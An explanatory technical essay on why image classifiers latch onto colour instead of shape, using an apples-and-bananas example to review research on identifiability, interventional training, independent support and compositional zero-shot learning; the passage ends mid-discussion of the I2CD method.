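Calling colour spurious means that it does not determine the class, but "determine" can mean at least three things here.

"Causal" can refer to the rule that people use when they label pictures. *The relative contribution of shape and colour to object memory* reviews evidence that naming and categorising objects depend heavily on shape. For example, young children who learn a made-up noun for one object extend it to others of the same shape rather than the same colour. By this rule, yellow apples and wax apples are both apples. The rule depends on the labels, though. Colour would probably be part of the rule for telling lemons from limes, because they are much closer in shape than apples and bananas are.

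It can also refer to biology. A banana plant produces fruit that is long and, when ripe, usually yellow, so the species causes both the shape and the colour:

species → shape → image

species → colour → image

This fits the definition of Suter and colleagues, who allow the label to be one of the confounders, but the two factors are now shape and colour, and the species causes both. Painting an apple yellow does not change its species, and neither does carving it into the shape of a banana. Shape and colour are therefore evidence of the species but do not determine it. Shape is the better evidence across different markets because apples come in several colours but are nearly always round. A classifier that uses colour infers a cause from its effect, which is reasonable but goes wrong on varieties missing from its training data.

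The third meaning is sufficiency for the label, as Wang and Jordan define it. This differs slightly from the labelling rule, because "red and round" is sufficient for "apple" even if everyone who labels the pictures ignores red.

For telling apples from bananas, colour seems spurious in the first and third senses. In the biological sense, it is a real clue but less reliable than it appears in Set A.

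### What people do with colour

People use colour to recognise fruit. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, first asked 30 students to list visual features of various objects and name each object's typical colour. All of them said bananas are typically yellow, and 83% listed yellow before any other feature. For apples, 97% said red, but only 53% listed it first. The researchers call an object colour-diagnostic if people associate it strongly with one colour.

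In a later experiment, another 30 students read the name of an object, saw a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Each picture showed an object in its typical colour, in grey or in a wrong colour, such as blue for a banana.

| Average response time | Typical colour | Grey | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-diagnostic objects | 612 ms | 667 ms | 718 ms |
| Other objects | 630 ms | 635 ms | 662 ms |
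| Apple | 522 ms | 627 ms | 650 ms |
| Banana | 564 ms | 620 ms | 619 ms |

The students responded about a tenth of a second more slowly to colour-diagnostic objects in the wrong colour than in the typical one. The differences for the other objects were not statistically reliable. Across all objects, the students got only 2% wrong in the typical colour and 5% in the wrong colour. The log-odds rule, by contrast, gets most yellow apples wrong.

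The comparison somewhat favours people, because they had read the object's name before they saw the picture, and the wrong colours were ones they did not associate with the object. A yellow apple is a harder test because yellow suggests a different fruit, but it is also easier because most people have seen yellow apples.

Other studies disagree about how much colour helps. Tanaka and Presnell cite several that found no effect. They also discuss *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993), which found that people named food faster when it was shown in colour, but that the benefit did not depend on how diagnostic the colour was. *The role of color information on object recognition* (Bramao, Reis and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found a moderate effect. Colour improved recognition by 0.28 standard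 deviations on average, by 0.43 for colour-diagnostic objects such as bananas and by 0.18 for others.

People may also rely more on colour when shape is hard to see. When Tanaka and Presnell blurred the pictures, average response times rose from 753 to 932 ms, but they rose less for colour-diagnostic objects. This difference held when analysed across participants but not across objects, so it may not extend to other objects. Similarly, under the log-odds rule, if blur doubled the noise in the shape reading, the weight on shape would fall from 2 to 0.5 while the weight on colour stayed at 8. If colour could never affect the representation of fruit type, it couldn't help the model recognise blurred or half-hidden fruit.

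## Can the factors be learned when fruit type and colour go together?

A definition of a disentangled representation is of little use if the training photographs fit several representations equally well. Researchers call a factor identifiable if any two representations that fit unlimited data of the same kind equally well must agree about it, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the numbers in the representation. If two such representations disagree about yellow apples, more photographs of the same kind won't settle which one is right.

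Fruit type is not identifiable from Set A, which has only red apples and yellow bananas. Let tᵢ be 1 if image i shows an apple and 0 if it shows a banana, and let kᵢ be 1 if the fruit is red and 0 if it is yellow. Then tᵢ = kᵢ for all 1,000 images, so for any classifier f and any penalty L

Σ L(tᵢ, f(xᵢ)) = Σ L(kᵢ, f(xᵢ))

If every apple in the photographs is red and every banana is yellow, labelling them "apple" or "banana" divides them exactly as labelling them "red" or "yellow" does. Somebody has to add outside knowledge to make a loss favour shape because shape determines the fruit type, for example by converting the photographs to greyscale.

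Wang and Jordan's supervised method trains a network to find features with a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). If a spurious feature and a non-spurious one always occur together, the method captures neither, because the data do not determine either feature's PNS. On Set A, the representation would leave out both the shape and the colour of the fruit.

### Learning from images alone

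In 2019, Locatello and others proved that no method is guaranteed to learn a disentangled representation without labels or built-in assumptions about the data or the model. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) restates this result. It holds even when the factors are independent, which should be a much easier case than Set A.

A rotation shows why. Suppose that shape s and colour c are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new numbers:

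s′ = (s + c)/√2

c′ = (s − c)/√2

Each new number also has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (Var(s) − Var(c))/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly normal. We can recover the old numbers from the new ones as s = (s′ + c′)/√2 and c = (s′ − c′)/√2. We can therefore rewrite any process that makes images from s and c as one that makes the same images from s′ and c′.

But s′ and c′ are entangled. If we raise c by 1 and leave s alone, s′ rises by 0.71 and c′ falls by 0.71. We cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which pair is the real one, because both pairs predict the same images with the same frequencies. The argument also covers independent factors that do not follow a bell curve, because we can stretch each factor until it follows one, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching.

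Despite the theorem, variational autoencoders (VAEs) sometimes learn well-disentangled representations without supervision. But the results vary widely, and according to Locatello and colleagues, it is hard to pick out the good models without labels.

Many of these methods reward independent numbers, which rules out separate codes for type and colour in Set A, where the two go together. One number for "red apple or yellow banana" and another for lighting could be independent without losing information, so training towards independence favours merging type with colour. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied such cases in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. According to the summary of that large-scale study in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, by Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues, several leading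 methods failed to disentangle pairs of correlated factors.

### A few factor labels

The remedy that takes the least work is to label the factors in a small share of the images. Locatello and colleagues trained over 52,000 models on four datasets of simple shapes, cars and toys, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset. They used the labels in two ways: to choose the best of many VAEs trained without labels, and to add a term to the training loss.

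Labels worked both for choosing a model and as part of the training loss. Adding as few as 100 labels to the loss gave better disentanglement than using them only to choose a model. Choosing a model still worked when the researchers grouped each factor's values into at most five categories, made 10% of the labels random, or labelled only two of the factors. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

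These experiments assume that the factors vary independently, so a random hundred images include many combinations. In Set A, all hundred labelled images would be red apples or yellow bananas, so the colour labels would still divide the images exactly as the fruit labels do. In Set C, which adds ten yellow apples, a random hundred images contain one yellow apple on average, with about a 35% chance of none.

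Set B adds green apples and green bananas, so labelling all of it makes the type and colour columns differ. But a rule that uses shape for green fruit and colour for the rest still predicts every type label correctly. To exclude that rule, we need either an image that contradicts it or an assumption about how the network computes the type.

### Pairs of images and interventions

Someone could change a factor instead of labelling it. For example, they could photograph an apple, paint it and photograph it again, giving images x and x′ that differ only in colour. Without needing colour labels, training can then add a penalty such as |z(x) − z(x′)|², where z is the part of the representation that should capture fruit type.

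Set A contains no pairs that differ only in colour, because whenever the colour changes the fruit changes too. We would have to make them, and a pair that goes from red to yellow would include a yellow apple, the combination we wanted the network to recognise without having seen it. Painting the fruit green avoids this, but the rule that uses shape only for green fruit would still pass, because it gives the red apple and the green apple the same label.

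To collect interventional data, somebody sets the colour at random across a group of fruit, without having to photograph each fruit twice as they would for pairs. If they take 20 fruits at random from Set A and toss a coin to decide whether to spray each one red or yellow, they get about five of each combination. About half the fruits are then new combinations (yellow apples and red bananas), and type and colour are independent within this group.

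Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, argue that ordinary training wastes this information by treating the interventional examples like any others. They tested this on artificial data resembling Set A. Each example is a point on a windmill, where factor A determines the blade and factor B determines the distance from the centre. The blades bend, so A is harder to read than B, much as shape is harder to read than colour. In ordinary examples B always equals A, and in interventional ones a coin toss sets B.

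With ordinary training on 40,000 points, 400 of them interventional, accuracy at predicting A was 99.97% on ordinary points and 58.56% on interventional ones. B equals A by chance in half of the interventional points, so that half is no harder than ordinary points. Accuracy on the other half, where A and B differ as they do for yellow apples and red bananas, must therefore have been about 17%.

Their method, RepLIn, gives each factor its own part of the representation and minimises

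prediction error + λ₁ · (dependence between the two parts, on interventional examples only) + λ₂ · (a penalty if a part says little about its own factor)

The second term applies only to interventional examples because the factors are independent only in those examples. Without the third, the network could make the parts independent by filling them with irrelevant numbers. The table gives the accuracy in predicting A on interventional examples. A is 1 in 60% of them, so always guessing 1 would score 60%.

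| Share of training data from interventions | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary training, interventional examples resampled | 70.2% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.9% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| RepLIn, interventional examples resampled | 78.4% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 88.5% |

Resampling means showing the network interventional examples as often as ordinary ones. RepLIn did better than both resampling alone and group DRO with the same data. Ordinary training still did poorly when half the data were interventional. Sreekumar and Boddeti explain this with a linear model in which β is the share of interventional data and σ² is the noise in the reading of A. The weight that the best predictor of A puts on the reading of B contains the factor (1 − β)σ², so it is zero only if all the data are interventional or the reading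 of A has no noise. So as long as the reading of shape is noisy and some of the training fruit has its usual colour, using colour lowers the average error.

RepLIn had a smaller advantage in other tests. On CelebA portraits, where the researchers made smiling predict gender, its accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points less than with resampling alone. In a test with five factors, RepLIn raised accuracy on one of them from about 80% to 95% when half of the data were interventional, but it gave no consistent benefit at 10% or below. Users must also specify which examples are interventional, which factor somebody changed, and which other factors normally influence it. Someone who downloads photographs usually lacks this information, which a photographer who sprays the fruit would have.

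### Learning the factors from other images

Shape and colour are not specific to fruit, so a network could learn to separate them on other objects and then apply that separation to fruit. Saranrittichai and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on what is essentially Set A with five fruits. In training, apples were red, bananas yellow, blueberries blue, peppers green and raspberries magenta. The test covered all 25 combinations of fruit and colour, with the missing ones produced by recolouring photographs in software.

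The additional data, called the source domain, were computer-generated pictures of 50 object outlines in 12 colours. Lightness, texture and background also varied, and every combination was equally likely. The pictures include no yellow apples and cost little to make.

The network takes features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and computes five lists of numbers from them, one for each factor. On the source pictures, the classifier for each factor receives only that factor's list, so the shape list has to contain the shape. For the fruit, the researchers specify that fruit type should be predicted from the shape list and colour from the colour list. In the most successful version, the fruit images train only the final classifiers, not the part of the network that computes the lists.

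An answer counts as correct only if both the fruit and the colour are right, so random guessing scores 4%. The harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen (s) and unseen (u) combinations, 2su/(s + u), is high only if both accuracies are high.

| Training | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit only, separate lists | 100% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Fruit and source pictures, one shared list | 100% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
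| Fruit and source pictures, separate lists | 99.7% | 27.3% | 42.4% |
| The same, but fruit images cannot change the lists | 95.5% | 40.7% | 57.0% |

The source pictures helped only when the network had a separate list for each factor. With a shared list, the fruit classifiers could still use whichever feature was easiest. The pretrained features were the same in every row, so pretraining does not explain the gain.

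A control experiment in the appendix makes it fairly clear that source pictures help very little unless they break the link between shape and colour. Saranrittichai and colleagues ran it on drawings of ten animals, each with its own colour in training, rather than on fruit. They made two versions of the source data, both reduced to ten shapes and ten colours. The harmonic mean was 33.5% when shape and colour varied freely in the source, and 2.5% when each source shape had its own colour. Using more of the correlated animal pictures as the source gave 1.7%.

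The source pictures also need enough variety. Replacing the object outlines with handwritten digits lowered the harmonic mean on fruit from 56.0% to 46.9%. On the animals, getting close to the best result took about eight source colours but about 35 shapes, presumably because shapes can differ in many more ways than colours.

This approach doesn't make the fruit type identifiable from Set A. A person still has to specify that "apple" refers to shape. When Saranrittichai and colleagues instead took fruit type from the colour list and colour from the shape list, the harmonic mean was 1.1%. This swapped version fits all the training labels, because each colour identifies a fruit in training. Taking fruit type from the texture list gave 40%, since texture also differs between fruits.

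The network can learn the assignment itself if each fruit comes in at least two colours. With extra penalties to make it use one list per label, it scored 48.6%, compared with 52.3% when the assignment was made by hand. But in some runs it used texture rather than shape for fruit type.

Even the best version separated the factors only partly. On the animal pictures, a linear classifier identified the animal from the colour list 46% of the time and the colour from the shape list 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The method also performed poorly on photographs of clothes on people. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1.8% to 17.0%, but accuracy on seen ones fell from 92.7% to 32.7%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies was 22.3%, barely above the 21.0% for a method that used no source pictures. One likely reason is that the source pictures had plain backgrounds, so the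 network was never trained to separate an object from a real scene.

### Using which combinations occur

Labels, interventions and source pictures all take extra effort to obtain. Wang and Jordan propose replacing independence with a condition on the support, which they call independent support. It needs only the training images, as long as every combination occurs in them, however rarely.

The rotation from earlier shows how this can help. Let s and c each range from 0 to 1, so that they fill a square. If s + c = 0, both must be 0, so s − c can only be 0, but if s + c = 1, s − c can be anything from −1 to 1. The range of one rotated number depends on the other, so the support reveals the rotation.

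Checking whether the values fill the square does not reveal every kind of mixing. If we stretch each factor so that its values follow a bell curve, rotate the two factors together and then undo the stretching, the results are mixed but still fill the square. Wang and Jordan's theorem therefore needs further assumptions about how any two candidate representations are related. Other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

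To measure how far a representation is from independent support, they rescale each number to run from 0 to 1. They then list every combination that could be made from the separate values and find how far each one is from the nearest combination that occurs. The largest of these distances is the independence-of-support score (IOSS), and 0 is the best result. For perfect codes of fruit type and colour, with apple = 0, banana = 1 and the colours spaced evenly in the order red, yellow, green, the scores are:

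| Training set | Missing combinations | IOSS of the perfect codes |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | yellow apple, red banana | 1 |
| Set B | yellow apple, red banana | 0.5 |
| Set C | red banana | 1 |
| Set C plus one red banana | none | 0 |

So the ten yellow apples in Set C don't change the score on their own, because red bananas are still missing. If yellow apples are missing as well, as in Set A, using the score as a training penalty can be harmful. Suppose the network represents each fruit with two numbers, one that is 0 for red apples and 1 for yellow bananas, and another for lighting. This representation gets a perfect score of 0 if every fruit appears in every light, while the correct separation of type and colour gets the worst score in the table. The penalty would therefore push the network to merge type and colour, just as a penalty on dependence would.

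Where all combinations do occur, IOSS works much better than a test of independence. Wang and Jordan selected images from four datasets so that the factors had a correlation above 0.8. For each dataset, they compared the true factors with deliberately mixed versions. IOSS identified the true factors in 89% to almost 100% of the comparisons. Total correlation, a standard measure of dependence between several numbers, did so in 86% for one dataset and in 16% or less for the other three. It was usually lower for the mixed versions because the true factors were correlated.

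In practice, rare combinations are also often missing from the small batches on which networks train. A random batch of 64 images from Set C contains no yellow apple about half the time, and if one red banana were added to Set C, only about 6% of batches would contain it. The penalty uses only the images in the batch, so it is calculated as if the missing combinations did not exist.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) later used the same condition, and *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) turns it into a training procedure. The procedure takes the codes of two images, chooses at random which image supplies each part, and generates a picture from the mixed code. The loss is low if the picture is realistic according to a pretrained image generator and encoding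 it gives back the mixed code.

The procedure assumes that every mixture of correctly separated parts is a possible image. With Set A, combining the type of a red apple with the colour of a yellow banana would make a yellow apple. A generator trained only on Set A would rate that picture as unrealistic, so the loss would penalise the separation we want.

### Recovery on realistic images

Most of these methods first succeeded on simple computer-generated images. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a more realistic benchmark of detailed simulated scenes whose true factors are known. They tested several methods on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials.

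They report two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true factor with one learned number and averages the strength of the correlations. R² measures how well all the learned numbers together predict the factors. The difference matters because the rotated numbers s′ and c′ have an R² of 1 but an MCC of only 0.71. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in theory in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*. Subspace identifiability means that the learned numbers contain exactly the information in the factors but may mix them, whereas component-wise identifiability means that each learned number corresponds to a single factor.

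| Method | Information used | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | the true factor values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | groups of images in which the factors are distributed differently | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | comparisons between images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | several views that share some factors | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | an assumption that few factors affect each other | 0.26 | 0.32 |

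Three of the four methods without factor labels captured most of the information but did not separate it by factor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the images did not meet their assumptions and two of them, Contrastive Learning and Multiview, are designed only to recover groups of factors. Sufficient Change needs at least 2n + 1 groups of images if n factors change between groups, but it had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated enough groups for the spring scene, the method's MCC clearly improved. They tested five other methods on video, and none had an MCC above about 0.25.

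More recent results with interventions are better. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) recovered the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images without training on angle labels. For each joint, they generated two sets of images that differed only in the distribution of that joint's angle. They trained the network so that each change in distribution affected only one learned number.

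Averaged over the joints, the squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 19 degrees. A supervised method had a typical error of about 22 degrees with labels for 1% of the images, 16 degrees with 5% and 4 degrees with all of them. So learning from interventions was about as accurate as supervised learning with a few thousand labelled poses. This comparison doesn't count another 1,000 poses with known angles, which the researchers used to convert the learned numbers into angles.

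They also tried a harder and more realistic case, continuous video in which moving one joint usually moved others too. Here they aimed only to concentrate the information about the joints in one part of the representation, without separating the joints from each other. With a 32-number representation, that part explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when they trained the network only to reconstruct the images. For fruit, this weaker goal would mean separating the combination of type and colour from the lighting, which would not help the network recognise a yellow apple.

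The robot images were also much simpler than photographs of fruit, since only the joint angles varied, not the lighting or background. More importantly, the joints could move freely. Set A does not meet the assumption in Acartürk and colleagues' theory that every combination of factor values can occur, or the assumption in Li and colleagues' component-wise result that the factors are independent.

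## How can training keep fruit type and colour apart?

If people have labelled every fruit's type and colour, training can penalise a network for mixing the two. Most research that uses such labels concerns compositional zero-shot recognition, in which a classifier must name both labels of an image, such as (apple, yellow), even for combinations that are not in the training set. The training sets usually resemble Set B more than Set A, because most objects occur with several attributes.

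### Which intervention produced the image?

An ordinary classifier predicts labels from an image. Atzmon and colleagues reverse the direction and treat the labels as causes. The type of fruit produces features such as roundness, the colour produces features such as hue, and together these features produce the image. Type and colour can still be correlated because of how somebody collected the photographs. A yellow apple is then the result of an intervention that sets the type to apple and the colour to yellow, however rarely they occur together. To classify a photograph x, they choose the type t and colour k that maximise

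p(x | do(type = t, colour = k))

In their causal graph, the confounder affects the image only through the two labels, so this probability equals p(x | t, k). It doesn't depend on how common the combination is, which matters in Set C, where yellow bananas outnumber yellow apples by 50 to 1. Using the shape and colour readings from the earlier example, the best ordinary classifier for Set C gets about 23% of yellow apples right. If we knew p(x | t, k) for red and yellow apples and bananas, choosing the combination with the largest value would get the type right for 84.1% of yellow apples, the same as the shape rule. It would also get only 84.1% of ordinary fruit right.

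However, Sets A and B contain no yellow apples from which to learn p(x | apple, yellow). Atzmon and colleagues therefore build it from parts:

1. Each type and each colour has a learned prototype, a list of numbers written h_t or h_k.
2. One network maps the image to a type embedding, e_type, and another maps it to a colour embedding, e_colour. An embedding is also a list of numbers, and it should be close to the right prototype.
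3. A third network, g, takes a type prototype and a colour prototype and predicts the features of the image.
4. Every combination gets a score that adds three squared distances, and the lowest score wins.

score(t, k) = |e_type − h_t|²/σ_t² + |e_colour − h_k|²/σ_k² + |x − g(h_t, h_k)|²/σ_x²

In this score, x represents the image's features and each σ is a noise level. If the noise is Gaussian, the score approximates the negative logarithm of p(x | t, k), apart from constants.

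Suppose the prototypes are +1 for apple, −1 for banana, +1 for red and −1 for yellow, and every σ is 1. A photograph of a yellow apple has a type embedding of 0.8 and a colour embedding of −0.9. With made-up numbers for the image distance, the scores are:

| Combination | Type distance | Colour distance | Image distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (apple, yellow) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.20 | **1.25** |
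| (banana, yellow) | 3.24 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.15 |
| (apple, red) | 0.04 | 3.61 | 1.50 | 5.15 |
| (banana, red) | 3.24 | 3.61 | 2.60 | 9.45 |

The image distance alone favours the yellow banana, which is plausible because g was trained without yellow apples. The type distance outweighs it, but only because the type embedding measures shape. If the embedding measured colour instead, its value for this photograph would be about −0.9, and (banana, yellow) would have the lower total, 0.92 against 4.82.

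### The loss and the four independences

To make the type embedding measure the type, Atzmon and colleagues minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_data + λ₁ · L_indep + λ₂ · L_invert

L_data pulls each embedding towards the right prototype. Its triplet loss also pushes the image features to be closer to g's prediction for the right combination than to its prediction for a wrong one. L_invert trains the prototypes so that a simple classifier can recover the labels from them. Without it, the network could reduce the distances between embeddings and prototypes to zero by putting them all at the same point.

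L_indep penalises departures from four independences that follow from the causal graph. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among images with the same".

| Condition | Meaning for fruit |
|---|---|
| e_type ⊥ colour \| type | Among apples, the type embedding does not depend on the colour label |
| e_colour ⊥ type \| colour | Among yellow fruit, the colour embedding does not depend on the type label |
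| e_type ⊥ e_colour \| type | Among apples, the two embeddings do not vary together |
| e_type ⊥ e_colour \| colour | Among yellow fruit, the two embeddings do not vary together |

The penalty needs a measure of dependence that training can reduce step by step. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Take the n apples in a batch of images, and let the rows of U be their type embeddings and the rows of V their colour labels, coded as numbers. Then

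HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)², with K = UUᵀ and L = VVᵀ

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is a matrix that subtracts the average. The computation is repeated for bananas, and the penalty is the average over the types. If U and V each hold one number per image, HSIC is the square of their covariance.

This simple version uses a linear kernel, which Atzmon and colleagues chose because it has no extra settings to tune. With more flexible kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two quantities are independent, but with the linear kernel and a colour label, it is zero whenever the *average* type embedding is the same for every colour.

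The log-odds from the earlier example, 2x_s + 8x_c, average 10 for red apples and −6 for yellow ones. Suppose a network uses them as its type embedding, and we code yellow as 1 and red as 0. If half the apples were yellow, the covariance would be −0.25 × 16 = −4 and the penalty 16. In Set C, only 10 of the 510 apples are yellow, so the covariance is about −0.31 and the penalty 0.09. In Set A, every apple is red, so the penalty is 0. The penalty is therefore smallest in the sets where colour is most misleading.

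The conditions on the two embeddings can still have an effect in Set A because the readings vary between red apples. The embeddings' covariance among red apples is 20 if both equal 2x_s + 8x_c, but 0 if one uses only shape and the other only colour. The penalty can therefore push the embeddings to use different evidence, but it cannot determine which should measure shape, because a network that puts colour in the type embedding and shape in the colour embedding fits Set A just as well.

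Set B rules out that swap because colour does not distinguish a green apple from a green banana. But the rule that uses shape only for green fruit can still go unpenalised, as it did with the earlier conditional test.

Atzmon and colleagues also relate their loss to the interventional robustness score, which is based on how far the average type embedding moves when somebody sets the colour. They show that the two conditions on labels reduce this movement. The derivation covers all colours, but the training photographs can test it only for the colours in which each fruit occurs.

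### Why the independence has to be conditional

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that making the two embeddings independent across all fruit destroys information whenever the factors are correlated. This method is simpler than first grouping the images by type or colour, but type and colour are correlated in all three training sets. Embeddings that perfectly determined both factors would therefore share information, so if the embeddings share none, at least one of them must fail to determine its factor.

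They therefore penalise the mutual information I between the codes only among images that share a label. For fruit, the loss is

prediction error + I(z_type; z_colour | type) + I(z_type; z_colour | colour)

This is zero under the same conditions that Atzmon and colleagues impose on the two embeddings.

A linear example shows the difference. Two factors, say shape and redness, follow bell curves with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 in training. The network receives a noisy reading of each, x₁ and x₂, and estimates both factors. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.01, but its results correspond to 0.1.) The table shows how each method estimates shape, and how much of the variation in the factors its estimates explain.

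| Training | Estimate of shape | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Plus outright independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Plus conditional independence | a multiple of x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When training only minimises prediction error, the shape estimate uses the colour reading to compensate for noise, which helps until the correlation between shape and colour disappears. If training requires the shape and colour estimates to be independent, the shape estimate subtracts the colour reading, so a red apple is rated less apple-like than a yellow one. If training requires only conditional independence, the shape estimate does not use the colour reading. This lowers accuracy by one percentage point on data like the training set, but accuracy does not fall when the correlation changes.

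Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so Funke and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator. They take all the apples in a batch and shuffle the colour codes among them. They train the discriminator to distinguish the shuffled pairs of codes from the real ones, and they train the main network to make that impossible. If the type code of an apple also contained its exact shade of red, the two codes in a shuffled pair would often indicate different shades, and the discriminator could detect the mismatch.

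They tested this on CelebA portraits, selected so that gender and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the errors on portraits with the same correlation.

| Group | Prediction error only | Plus outright independence | Plus conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
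| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

If the four groups were equally common, the average error would be 22.8% without a penalty, 22.3% with outright independence and 15.5% with conditional independence. All four groups occurred in training, so this tests rare combinations, like the yellow apples in Set C, rather than unseen ones. The method also requires labels with a fixed list of values, and somebody has to know in advance which correlations to ignore.

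### What the independence loss gains and costs

Atzmon and colleagues did test combinations absent from training. They generated AO-CLEVr, a set of images that each show one sphere, cube or cylinder in one of eight colours. The set has 7,500 images of each of the 24 combinations, with varying size, material, position and lighting. An answer counts as correct only if both the shape and the colour are right.

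With half the combinations absent from training, the paper's method was 47% accurate on unseen combinations and 84% accurate on seen ones. The main comparison method, which matches images to whole combinations without separate embeddings for shape and colour, got 26% and 86%. The researchers also added only the independence loss to another baseline, which predicts shape and colour with two separate classifiers. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 38% on unseen combinations and fell from 85% to 82% on seen ones. This is better evidence that the loss itself helps, because the rest of the baseline stayed the same.

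The full method's accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 78% to 23% as the share of combinations absent from training rose from 20% to 70%. In one of the splits with half the combinations absent, 82% of the errors on unseen combinations had the right colour but the wrong shape.

These figures are probably optimistic. Atzmon and colleagues used the same unseen combinations to choose each method's settings and to test it, so labelled images of yellow apples would have influenced the result. They also ran a stricter version that used different unseen combinations for each purpose. In its hardest case, with 30% of the combinations in training, their method got 15.7% of the unseen combinations right, compared with 9.1% for the method without separate embeddings.

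They also used Zappos, a set of 33,000 photographs of shoes, each labelled with one of 16 materials and one of 12 types, such as "leather sandal". The independence loss raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 22.5% to 26.6%, but lowered it on seen ones from 45.5% to 39.7%. Both changes are only about one and a half times their standard errors over five runs, so the evidence is weaker than for the coloured shapes. In a separate comparison, the full method made more errors on seen combinations than the method that matches whole combinations, especially on leather ankle boots. It mostly labelled these as suede or full-grain leather. The researchers take this as a sign that it was less biased towards "leather", the most common material in training.

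This trade-off is expected, because the loss discourages the network from using correlations between the factors, and those correlations help on combinations that occurred in training. In the example with two readings, ignoring colour improved overall accuracy only if more than about 16% of the test fruit was unusually coloured. For the test results, the equivalent threshold is the drop in accuracy on familiar combinations divided by the sum of that drop and the gain on unseen ones.

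| Test | Familiar combinations | Unseen or rare combinations | Pays if unseen or rare ones exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, full method instead of matching whole combinations | 86% → 84% | 26% → 47% | 9% |
| Coloured shapes, independence loss added to two classifiers | 84.5% → 82.1% | 18.9% → 38.3% | 11% |
| CelebA, conditional independence added | 95.5% → 91% | 59% → 78% | 19% |
| Shoes, independence loss added | 45.5% → 39.7% | 22.5% → 26.6% | 59% |

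The loss is worth using on the coloured shapes even if unusual combinations are fairly uncommon in the test, but on the shoes only if they make up most of it. One likely reason is that a shoe's material is much harder to see than a cube's colour, so guessing the material from the type of shoe helps the network more.

### A benchmark with unreliable labels

Atzmon and colleagues decided that the labels in a third dataset, MIT-States, were too noisy to test the task. The dataset seems better suited to the fruit problem because it contains photographs of ordinary objects with labels such as "sliced" or "wet". But the labels came from an early image search engine, which relied on the text around each picture.

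People looked at 500 of the images, each with the object named, and chose the two adjectives from the dataset that described it best. For an apple, the list included green, yellow and red but not black. Their first choice matched the dataset's label only 32% of the time, and one of their two choices matched it 47% of the time. Picking the second adjective at random would have produced a match 42% of the time. The people were paying attention, since one of their two choices was right on all 30 control questions with obvious answers.

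The researchers conclude that about 70% of the labels are noise. That may be too high, because several adjectives can fit the same picture and people may prefer a different one from the label. But some labels are plainly wrong. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, mention a picture labelled "pierced bear" that actually shows a brown ceramic pot. The dataset also has overlapping classes, such as "animal" and "horse". It is still a standard benchmark, but small differences in scores on it mean little.

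### Methods since 2020

Zhang and colleagues looked for the numbers in the type representation that depend on colour. Given pictures of a red apple and a green apple, for example, their method computes how strongly the score for "apple" responds to a small change in each number. If the response differs a lot between the two pictures, the number probably depends on colour. The method sets those numbers to zero and trains the classifier to recognise the fruit from the rest. It needs the same fruit in at least two colours, so it could use Set B but not Set A.

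More recent methods start from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, and learn to match images with phrases such as "a photo of a yellow apple". In *I2CD* (AAAI 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues try to simulate interventions directly. An invertible network T splits an image's features into a type code and a colour code. The method combines the type code of a red apple with the colour code of a green one, uses T⁻¹ to turn them into features for an imaginary picture, and splits those features again with T. The loss then trains the model to predict "apple" from the recovered type code.

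There seems to be a problem with this step. Because T is exactly invertible, splitting the combined features returns the same two codes that went in:

T(T⁻¹(z_type, z_colour)) = (z_type, z_colour)

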